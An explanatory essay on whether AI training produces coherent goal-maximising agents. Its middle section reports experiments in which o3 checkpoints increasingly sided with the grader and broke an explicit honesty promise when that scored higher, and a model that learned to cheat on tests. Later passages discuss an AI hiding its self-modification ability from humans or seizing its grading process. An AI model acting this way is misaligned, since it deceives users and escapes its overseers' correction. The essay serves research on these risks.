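According to shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope began to publish in 2022, a reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whichever computations led to it. It doesn't automatically make the AI want reward, or anything else that all the rewarded actions have in common. Training instead produces a collection of "shards", learned influences on behaviour that become active in particular contexts.

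*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) gives an example of Turner's that shows how narrow such an influence can be. A robot rewarded for clearing up might learn to grab whatever its vision system classifies as trash near the centre of its view. Nothing in this pattern refers to a clean room. Suppose the robot has also learned to keep away from stairs, and then sees a crisp packet on the top step. It may go for the packet if it is bright and close, but stay away if the light is poor. No fixed trade-off between cleanliness and safety explains both choices, so the robot is only partly coherent.

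An agent with many values can still be a strict maximiser, like the AI with 200 strange wants. Shard theory predicts partial coherence only if the weight of each value changes with the context and the agent has no stable preference about those changes.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a 2023 LessWrong essay by DragonGod, draws on shard theory to argue that strict maximisation is unnatural for learned systems. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if its decisions are well described as maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. He or she argues that no human or other animal is strongly coherent, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce a system that is. DragonGod asks those who disagree to explain why animals and large trained models, which operate in rich environments, haven't become strongly coherent, and to show that systems become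 more coherent with more training.

The essay's definition is narrower than strict expected utility maximisation. An AI that always gave the same weight to keeping its promises could fall outside the definition and still fit a single utility function that counts broken promises as part of the outcome. The observation about animals is also limited evidence, because evolution and machine learning differ in so many ways. DragonGod describes the argument as low-confidence speculation, but is right that success at many tasks doesn't show that one goal lies behind all of them, which leaves a real gap in the case for strict maximisers.

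One objection to shard theory is that stored patterns are useless in a situation unlike any the AI has seen. An AI that acts on its own must invent new patterns, and it needs some aim to judge which ones are good. But one critic who argued this way still expected realistic systems to end up with separate goals implied by their rewards, as humans may have.

Experiments on simpler agents show that a single source of reward doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. In one, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, then tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the features that stand out most to an agent drive how its behaviour generalises.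 An agent that follows whatever stands out could behave very consistently within one kind of environment and quite differently in another.

### Training for long tasks

Defenders of Yudkowsky's view can reply that developers are now deliberately training AI to pursue goals for long periods. Apollo Research studies whether AIs will scheme against their developers, and its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists reinforcement learning on longer tasks among the trends the organisation wants to understand.

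Some kinds of inconsistency lower an AI's score on long tasks. Suppose an AI spends eight hours moving a hospital's records to a new database. In the first hour it values safety and writes careful checks, but in the third it values speed and deletes them. It will probably score worse than an AI that settled on one balance between safety and speed at the start. Training should therefore favour AIs whose priorities stay stable for the length of a task.

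Different tasks may require different priorities. One customer may want careful checks, while another may want a quick draft that nobody will keep, and an AI that insisted on careful checks would score badly on the second task. To do well on both, the AI must take its priorities from the instructions and keep them until it finishes. Long tasks are good evidence that training selects for steady priorities within a task, but weak evidence that the same utility function governs all tasks.

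But an AI might have a single goal behind all these temporary ones, such as following instructions or doing whatever gets a high score. Either goal would lead it to work carefully for the hospital and write a quick draft for the other customer.

### Measuring reward-seeking

An AI that wants high scores behaves just like one that wants what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, so the two goals are difficult to tell apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what models believe about the grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on those beliefs.

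They started with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They then trained models further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents describing what different authorities wanted. For one copy of a model, the documents might say that the grader preferred double quotes and users preferred single quotes. For another copy, they said the reverse. If f is one of the two styles, and R is how often a copy used it, the measure is:

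R(grader wants f, users don't) − R(users want f, grader doesn't)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, between the grader and a fictional EU law on clear code.

The opposing preferences were necessary because models infer one authority's preferences from another's. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When they told it in an early test only that EU law favoured a certain style, it adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would support the law. The researchers conveyed the preferences through documents rather than stating them in the prompt because some models recognised such prompts as tests. One model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this.

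To check the method, Højmark and colleagues took gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and trained three versions of it, each to please a different authority. The method correctly identified the authority in each case.

They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training, from a run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints sided with the grader more often as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so training had not just made the model more responsive to whatever it read in the documents.

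In another test, with a more serious conflict, the model had explicitly promised to be honest but could only complete its task by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, with about 300 runs in each case.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
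|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded completion, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high for the early checkpoint and nearly 70 times as high for the late one. The late checkpoint sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning and broke the promise anyway.

The gaps between the columns are more informative than the percentages. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much. But the mentions of honesty can't easily explain why the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

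A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned in training to cheat on its tests for higher scores shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

Reinforcement learning may not increase reward-seeking in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so the null result doesn't refute the original one.

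### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for explaining why such traits spread. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it against real training runs.

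An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The model divides an AI's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about the grader and those in which it uses a local skill, meaning a method specific to that task. Let p be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the grader, and let G and L be the average scores of the two approaches. The model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is:

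rate of change of p = p × (1 − p) × (G − L)

If reasoning about the grader gets higher scores, G − L is positive and p grows. Growth is slow when p is close to 0, because the AI rarely tries that approach, and when p is close to 1, because little is left to replace.

The scores change too, because the AI gets better at whatever it practises. Suppose p starts at 1% and reasoning about the grader works better at first. The local skill still gets 99% of the practice, so it may catch up before p has grown much. G − L then falls to zero and p stops growing. On a single task, reward-seeking can therefore lose despite its initial advantage. It wins if that advantage is large enough or if the AI improves at it much faster.

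More tasks change the result if learning transfers between them. Suppose developers have 100 hours of training to use, and compare two strategies that get equal practice. With one task, each strategy gets the benefit of all 100 hours. Now suppose there are 100 tasks with one hour each. A trick that works on only one task gets one hour. If reasoning about the grader transfers at a rate of 10%, then on each task it gets:

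1 + 99 × 0.10 = 10.9 hours

Variety can matter even when total training stays the same. With these illustrative numbers, both strategies get less practice per task than before, but the general one loses much less.

In the toy model, reward-seeking can take over even when p starts very low, provided there are enough different training environments. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log graph, so each tenfold drop in the starting value of p multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor each time.

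The result holds only if reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The model also assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't improve attempts that involve reasoning about the grader, an assumption its author considers unrealistic. A commenter thought the model should account for the effort of learning each approach. If an AI needs the local skill anyway, reasoning about the grader as well may not be worth the effort.

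The same commenter observed that arithmetic probably transfers well between tasks too, and arithmetic isn't a form of reward-seeking. The mathematics supports a prediction about any general strategy, so honesty or careful checking could also spread if they earned high scores on many tasks. Yudkowsky's general search is also a general strategy, so varied training gives some support to his claim that training will find it. Shard theory is strongest where tasks are few and different, with little transfer between them.

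### Whether seeking reward amounts to one utility function

An AI that always chose the action with the highest expected score would be a strict expected utility maximiser, with the score as its utility. Reinforcement learning encourages this behaviour within a task. Suppose one approach scores 60 points for certain, and another has a 70% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores nothing. An AI that prefers the certain 60 gives up 10 points on average. Since training usually favours the highest average score, it pushes the AI towards the gamble, even if nobody tries to exploit the AI's preferences. This is a better argument for the independence axiom than most of the money-pump arguments, but it applies only to gambles over the score.

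Training doesn't push an AI to make consistent choices between tasks. An AI working on one task at a time never has to decide whether another point in mathematics is worth more than another point in programming. Its scores would be the same however it weighed the two, or if it didn't weigh them at all. A reward-seeking AI could therefore have preferences that are consistent within each task but incomplete across tasks.

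"Reward" could also mean several things. *Physics of RL* mentions that an AI might think about what the grader wants, about what will update its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or about a number stored in a particular part of a computer's memory. These nearly always go together during training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training favours equally. For instance, an AI that wants developers to deploy it has just as much reason to score well. The essay doesn't expect AIs to have clear-cut versions of any of these motivations, so a real AI might have a blurred mixture whose parts conflict only later.

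Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with context. A model might rely on its sense of what satisfies users in ordinary conversation, but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. Their experiments show which authority models follow when authorities conflict in certain coding tasks. The researchers didn't offer the models gambles or look for circular preferences, so the results can't show that a single utility function explains the choices. Even the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 9% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, though some of those runs may have been mistakes.

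Their measure also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake. A model might please its grader to avoid modification while it pursues another goal, which may or may not be consistent. The difference would matter most after a sharp left turn, when an AI may act where no grader is watching. A model that was only protecting another goal could then pursue it openly. One that cared about approval itself might try to seize control of the grading process, or it might act on habits from training.

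## Whether a capable agent would remove its own inconsistencies

Training may leave an AI with values that conflict, or with no fixed rate for trading some of them against others. A person with such values can reflect on them but can do little to change their own brain. A capable AI may have more options. Ngo suggests in *Coalitional agency* that it could select the data for its next round of training, choose which actions to try so that training strengthens some habits and not others, or persuade its developers to train it differently. So an agent that was only partly coherent after a sharp left turn might later remove some of its own inconsistencies.

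### The pressure towards coherence

Grace argues in her AI Impacts essay answering Shah that inconsistency creates a pressure towards coherence, which can act in three ways. An agent that keeps losing things it values has a reason to reform its own preferences. Its makers have a reason to make it less wasteful. More coherent agents also have an advantage when agents compete.

Grace illustrates the first route with Assistant-Bot, which buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, pays $2 more for an upgrade that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the $5 one. Some utility function fits these choices, as it would any behaviour. But if the bot simply prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs the two differently in different comparisons, then by its own preferences it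 is giving away a dollar a week and has a reason to change.

The second route need not lead to coherence, because developers push an AI towards their own preferences, which makes it only as coherent as those preferences are. Suppose an AI consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days. If its owner has just refused to pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI then pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to alter it even though its preferences are consistent.

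AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists roughly four conditions for an agent to remove its own inconsistencies: it can detect them, the likely losses from them are large enough to make fixing them a priority, it treats those losses as a reason to become coherent, and it can change its preferences. A very capable AI would probably find it easier than a person would to detect inconsistencies and change itself, but whether it would choose to do so depends on the situations it encounters and how it reasons.

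Grace guesses that an agent that removes its inconsistencies will stay much the same, but less conflicted. If it was indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as wanting to ride a dolphin. She also expects it to pursue its goals more forcefully, as a company would if it stopped rotating between three chief executives with different plans.

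Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and people still violate expected utility theory in the Allais problem. But humans have never had a good way to edit their preferences, and Grace notes that the strength of the pressure depends on how difficult reform is.

### When a repair is worth its cost

Suppose a flaw in an agent's preferences loses it 2 units of value each time it meets a certain kind of choice, and removing the flaw would cost 50 units of time and computing power. If the agent expects to meet the choice 10 times, the flaw will cost it 20 units, so it should leave the flaw alone. If it expects to meet the choice 1,000 times, the flaw will cost it 2,000 units, and a repair saves 1,950. It breaks even at 25 encounters. In general, if L is the loss per encounter, n the expected number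 of encounters and C the cost of the repair, the repair is worthwhile only if:

n × L > C

An agent that follows this rule stops making repairs before it is fully coherent, unless repairs use no resources. The flaws it keeps will be in choices that it seldom faces or where they do it little harm. Greater capability should make repairs require fewer resources, and an AI running as a million copies would face each kind of choice far more often. But a more capable agent also faces new kinds of choices that may expose new flaws. It also has to find a flaw before it can remove it, and with 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs to compare, even before the agent considers gambles.

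An agent may also put off an easy repair. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe an agent that values a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its full amount. On Tuesday it will choose between 16 units immediately and 30 units on Wednesday. The table shows how much it values each reward on Monday and on Tuesday.

| Day | 16 units on Tuesday | 30 units on Wednesday |
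|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 |
| Tuesday | 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 |

On Monday the agent wants to wait for the 30 units, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. No fixed utility function fits both preferences. The agent can fix this by changing its formula to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. If it does this on Monday, on Tuesday it will still value the 16 units at 8 and the 30 units at 10, so it will wait.

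Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AI might not make this change, at least at first:

- Its developers may have prevented it from changing its utility function.
- The change may conflict with something else it wants.
- It may be able to control its future self in another way, for example by leaving that self with less information.
- It may be hiding its ability to modify itself until humans can no longer stop it.
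- It may be racing to claim distant resources that the expansion of the universe is carrying out of reach, so that even a few nanoseconds are too expensive.
- The new formula needs a clock, and time passes at a different rate for an AI that travels very fast or goes near a black hole.

Hiding and racing would only delay the repair. A conflict with another goal could prevent it permanently.

### Whether an inconsistent agent can count its losses

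The rule for repairs assumes that the agent can measure its losses on a consistent scale, but an inconsistent agent may not have one. Grace accepts that a genuinely incoherent creature may have no reason, by its own standards, to become coherent.

The ice cream agent with circular preferences loses 3p on each round of three swaps, which looks like a waste to an observer. But the agent prefers the result of each swap to what it had before, even after paying the penny. It could conclude that the three swaps together are an improvement, and therefore that losing 3p is good.

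An inconsistency can spread to everything the agent values. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and £1 in one context, and between an apple and £2 in another. If it combines the two judgements, it values £1 and £2 equally. It can repeat this step until it values all sums of money equally, and then it has as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent.

The ice cream agent can recognise its loss by comparing vanilla and £1 directly with vanilla and 97p. It prefers the £1, and this comparison doesn't involve its conflicting preferences between flavours. To conclude that the loss was good, it would have to assume that a series of improvements is itself an improvement, which is the principle of transitivity that its own preferences violate. It still has to decide how to reform, because it could reverse any one of its three preferences between flavours, and its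 favourite would depend on which one it reversed.

Other inconsistencies may not cause the agent any loss it can count. Someone who gives both Allais answers may be content with them, as many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were with their violations of independence. An agent with incomplete preferences avoids sure losses if it remembers what it has turned down, as Thornley suggests. The agent that discounts future rewards can count its losses on either day, but it gets opposite answers, and Monday's preferences prevail only because Monday comes first. An agent should therefore be more likely to remove its circular preferences than its violations of completeness or independence.

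### Value systematisation

An agent might become more coherent even if its inconsistencies do it no harm, because it finds a simpler way to understand what it values. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes a process in which an agent learns to treat its existing values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists do something similar with beliefs. Evolutionary theory, for example, showed that many separate animal behaviours are examples of traits that help animals reproduce.

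Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only because it usually makes people better off, and may then start lying whenever lying would do more good.

Separate values can leave an agent without an answer when they conflict. Someone may think that it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, that it is wrong to push a person onto the tracks to stop the trolley, and that using a lever is morally no different from using one's hands. A single principle would give clearer guidance about a new case than these views do, but it may require the person to give up some of them. Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, where conservatism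 means keeping one's existing values and goals.

He expects early AGIs to have values such as obedience, honesty and curiosity, along with some that humans reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy. Training might systematise these values directly, because neural networks are biased towards simple solutions and developers often strengthen this bias. Or the AI might reason about how its values fit together, and further training might build its conclusions into its weights. Curiosity and a habit of stockpiling resources could become a desire for power over the world. Obedience and human morality could become a desire to do what people would have wanted in ideal circumstances.

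Ngo compares an AI to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. An AI might likewise systematise its values only when it meets a new kind of situation, which is one way its alignment could fail during a sharp left turn.

If systematisation went far enough, it might end in one simple goal. In a later series of essays, Ngo argued that more intelligent AIs will represent the world in a more compressed form, and that the simplest goals resemble filling the universe with some tiny pattern that means nothing to people. An AI with such a goal is called a squiggle maximiser, a newer name for the paperclip maximiser. Further training might discard a value that didn't fit, because if an AI merged nine of its ten values into one, the tenth would take up a disproportionate share of the remaining complexity.

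Ngo also gives reasons to doubt this outcome. An AI at least as conservative as a person would find the squiggle goal alien and hesitate to adopt it. What counts as simple also depends on the concepts an agent already has. Even a superintelligence would have concepts at many levels, so maximising human flourishing might be almost as simple for it as maximising some arrangement of molecules.

Human behaviour is mixed evidence about how strong the urge to systematise is. Ngo observes that people rarely feel it about their taste in food. A commenter cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people stories about disgusting but harmless acts and asked whether the acts were wrong. University students in Philadelphia readily gave reasons, while working-class adults a few blocks away were often baffled that anyone needed a reason. Systematising one's values may be a habit that some cultures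 teach, and intelligence alone may not produce it.

Another commenter compared moral judgement to chess, in which experts learn more and more exceptions rather than reducing what they know to one rule. An agent could likewise resolve each conflict between its values by adding an exception, such as "in this situation, honesty beats kindness". It might eventually have consistent preferences without anything like a simple goal. A simple goal also doesn't guarantee consistent preferences, since a utilitarian who cares only about welfare might still give the Allais answers when the prizes are lives saved.

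### Why an agent might protect the values it has

One critic of Ngo's account asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W, even if W explained all three. Someone who cares about two friends may work to improve the whole economy because the friends will benefit, but the economy remains a means of helping them. On this view, people who come to value the abstraction for its own sake have just lost track of what they wanted. Ngo agreed that this is probably part of what happens in humans. But he thinks the original values are often too vague to preserve as they are, and that a highly capable mind will notice parts of its thinking that don't make sense and correct them.

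The critic's question is based on Omohundro's 2008 argument that an agent has a reason not to change its utility function, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the agent's current goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this argument and proves that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Many learning systems don't meet these conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of model-free agents, which learn to choose rewarded actions without predicting their consequences.

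The theorem also assumes that the agent always takes the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, allowed the agent to make small mistakes and got a very different result. Their agent can earn up to 1 unit of value at each step, counts each step as worth γ times the one before, and may choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to ε. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the most future value it can have lost is the smaller of:

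ε / γ^(t−1) and 1 / (1 − γ)

The second quantity is the total value the agent can lose. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, this total is 10. The worst possible loss is only 0.01 at the first step, but it rises to about 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45, and by step 67 the agent may have lost everything. This can happen because the agent discounts the future, so a change that will ruin everything 66 steps later counts as only a tiny loss now.

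Agents that always optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or goals don't deteriorate in this way. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human corrects it, and they don't predict that every such agent will do this badly. But an agent that knew it made small mistakes would have good reason to be cautious about rewriting its goals, even to make them consistent.

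Goal preservation would keep a strict maximiser as it is, and it gives an agent with many values a reason to protect all of them. If an agent valued both welfare and honesty, a future self that cared only about welfare would be worse in one respect by the agent's present values, because it would no longer care about honesty for its own sake. Goal preservation therefore works against systematisation, and Ngo accepts that it is a strong reason for AIs to be conservative.

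However, no agent that learns can preserve its goals perfectly. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose highest goal is for their soul to go to heaven. The believer then becomes much smarter and realises that souls and heaven don't exist. To keep the goal unchanged, they would have to base every decision on increasingly convoluted guesses about what would be true if God did exist. It would be more sensible to drop the goal or adapt it, for example into a wish to avoid torture while alive.

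An agent could also keep all its values and set fixed rates for trading them off against each other. That would be enough to make it coherent, but each rate would favour some values over others.

### The agent as a committee

To see which repairs an agent with various values could accept, we can use Wentworth's model of an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and the power to veto any change. Suppose one member wants pepperoni on a shared pizza and the other wants mushrooms. They keep whichever topping they already have, because one of them would veto a switch. The committee has no preference between the two toppings, even though each member is a strict maximiser. It never pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, because it accepts a change only if no member objects. Wentworth showed that when the number of options is finite, some committee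 of this kind can represent any set of preferences without cycles. He thought the model described markets, and probably people, better than a single utility function does.

Soares later convinced him that the members of such a committee would want to change it. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that they would gain from a contract that completes the committee's preferences. Their example gives John and David these utilities for three of the toppings:

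| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose half the time they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With their vetoes, they refuse every offer, so John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If both give up these vetoes, they accept every offer, and the averages rise to 2 for John and 2.5 for David.

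The contract doesn't work if the offers are too uneven. Suppose 20% of the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and the other 80% of the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. David would give up anchovy far more often than he gained it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. John gives up his veto, and a single random draw decides whether David gives up his, with a 25% chance that he does.

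| Arrangement | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both give them up | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John gives his up, and David has a 25% chance of doing so | 1.4 | 2.8 |

With the lottery, they still expect to have anchovy 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, they have pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both of them prefer pepperoni. Whatever the result of the draw, a single ranking of the toppings will then fit the committee's choices, provided we count anchovy and pepperoni as tied if David keeps his veto.

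Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, and that a system with them will tend to complete them. They present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. The members plan ahead when they sign the contract but refuse any swap that makes them worse off at that moment, which is an odd combination. The members might also disagree about which offers are coming, and then no single lottery may suit them both.

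Thornley replied that the veto rule is at fault. An agent that looks ahead can accept anchovy without any contract whenever it knows it can then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. An agent that can't look ahead will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know this, so it will have no reason to change. Petersen made a similar point about agents that follow his rule for choosing plans. Thornley granted that a far-sighted designer might want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, and that training might also complete them. The contract argument is therefore stronger as an account of what developers or training might do to an agent than of what the agent would do to itself.

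Members of a committee may also fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all. A commenter imagined John and David dying on a desert island when a boat arrives with room for one. Neither will agree to let the other take the place. A coin toss would give each a 50% chance, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result. Another commenter pointed out that contracts can be expensive to make, and that even rational traders sometimes fail to make worthwhile deals when neither knows what the goods are worth to the other.

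### Coalitional agency

Ngo has proposed an alternative, coalitional agency, in which an agent's goals are subagents that look after their own interests and bargain without merging. The agent also has a general goal of systematising its values, which has to bargain with the others. A crude early goal may keep its influence over much cleverer later ones because it secured a deal first, much as an adult may still honour a childhood ambition. On this account, a squiggle maximiser appears only if the systematising goal has overwhelming bargaining power.

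Ngo tentatively suggests that a later self would keep deals made by an earlier, less intelligent self because an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. He adds that such deals become easier to keep as the agent gains resources.

In 2025 he developed the proposal by asking what happens when strict maximisers combine. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, if the combined agent is also a strict maximiser, then under some reasonable-looking assumptions its utility function must be a weighted average of theirs:

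U = w × (Alice's utility) + (1 − w) × (Bob's utility)

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a cake, and each values every extra slice as much as the last. The combined agent gives the whole cake to Alice if her weight, w, is above 0.5 and to Bob if it is below 0.5. If w is exactly 0.5, the agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so the slightest incentive could sway it. Alice and Bob could toss a coin, but an agent that prefers the coin toss to both of its possible results violates the independence axiom, and the loser will be tempted to break the deal. Ngo prefers procedures that each side has an incentive to follow, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. He thinks an AI's subagents might similarly settle disagreements through votes, auctions and prediction markets.

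One commenter replied that if Alice values every slice equally, she should be happy with an all-or-nothing deal. The combined agent could give the cake to whichever member was easier to supply, and before they knew who that was, both could expect more cake on average than from an even split. If each extra slice is worth less to them than the last, maximising a weighted average of their utilities produces a compromise anyway. Another commenter argued more generally that members should want a deal that nobody can improve for one of them without hurting another, and that every such deal comes from maximising some weighted average.

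Ngo accepted these points for ideal bargainers. In practice, he said, Alice and Bob have an incentive to lie about the costs while they bargain, and whichever one stops getting cake has an incentive to leave. If he is right, whether the parts of an AI would merge depends on how well they can see each other's values and hold each other to their promises. The parts of an AI that could read its own weights might do both much better than a company's departments can, which would make a merger more likely for an AI than for most human coalitions.

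Ngo expects coalitions and strict maximisers to become alike in the limit of perfect planning, but he thinks this limit is well beyond what he would call superintelligence. The chess program Stockfish can play moves that violate every usual principle because it calculates far enough ahead to verify that they work. An agent that can't plan this precisely in the real world benefits from having parts that can object to a clever plan, even if they can't express the objection in the planner's terms. But Ngo acknowledges that giving many subagents a say in every decision can make an organisation increasingly dysfunctional.

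A critic objected that coalitions are unstable because the members could simply choose one of themselves at random to rule. The agent would then maximise that member's utility and become a strict maximiser. Ngo replied that a random ruler is usually a very bad deal for everyone. For example, if Alice and Bob divide ten slices and each values a share at the square root of the number of slices, a random ruler who takes everything gives each of them an expected utility of:

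0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.58

An even split gives each of them a utility of √5, or about 2.24. Ngo's reply is a good argument against rule by one member, but it doesn't rule out a merger. A single agent that maximised the sum of their utilities would also give them five slices each, and it would be a strict maximiser.

Ngo conceded that coalitions can still collapse, just as countries often fall into dictatorship, but he argued that those countries tend to be overtaken by countries that avoid it. Another commenter doubted that this pattern would last, because democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century, and a dictator whose AIs did all the work would no longer depend on the population. The comparison also assumes that an AI whose internal coalition collapsed would have rivals able to overtake it. It might not have any if it had come out of a sharp left turn far ahead of all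 the others.

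## Whether more capable models fail more consistently

An AI might become more coherent as it becomes more capable, because training favours consistency or because the AI repairs its own inconsistencies. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He reasoned that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a severe constraint, which gets harder to satisfy as a system gets more complex. He had also noticed that when language models misbehaved, they almost never seemed to be pursuing another clear goal. Their mistakes depended on small details, such as the wording of the prompt. If he is right, a misaligned superintelligence is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue the wrong goal relentlessly.

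### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein tested the hypothesis by asking colleagues for their opinions. Four people listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human organisations. Five others ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and nobody did both rankings, so nobody could make the two fit a theory. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

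The people who ranked coherence often disagreed widely, perhaps because their instructions combined three criteria. They had to consider how well a single utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A large company may do badly on the first because it has many aims, but well on the third because its departments cooperate.

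Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested another explanation for the result, which is that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions. Jakub observes in *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* that the argument also extrapolates from several friends' ratings of existing entities to artificial general intelligence.

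Even if the trend is real, a less coherent agent can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested multiplying an agent's total capability by the share it applies coherently. An agent with 100 units of capability that applies 60% of them coherently has 60 effective units. One with 1,000 units that applies 20% of them coherently has 200.

### Bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein then helped to replace opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided the errors of language models into bias and variance. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high has bias, while one that gives a different reading each time has variance. The researchers gave a model the same task many times and used a standard formula:

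error = bias² + variance

They then defined error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, over a whole set of questions:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, while a value of 1 means its mistakes vary around a correct average.

The simplest case is a piece of code that either passes a test or fails it. If a model's code passes with probability p, then:

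- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p × (1 − p)

On a single test, error-incoherence (variance divided by error) equals the pass rate, p. A model that passes 80% of the time has an error of 0.20, of which 0.16 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 80%. A model that passes 20% of the time has the same variance but an error of 0.80, so its error-incoherence is 20%.

A high value can therefore go with very good performance. Consider two imaginary models:

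| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% |

Model B is more incoherent by this measure, but its error is an eighth of Model A's. Its results also vary less between attempts, with a variance of 0.04 compared with 0.10 for Model A. Model B would therefore be the better choice for running a power station.

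Hägele and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions from GPQA (difficult science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and on SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software. They also asked models about their attitudes to matters such as shutdown. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. All date from 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

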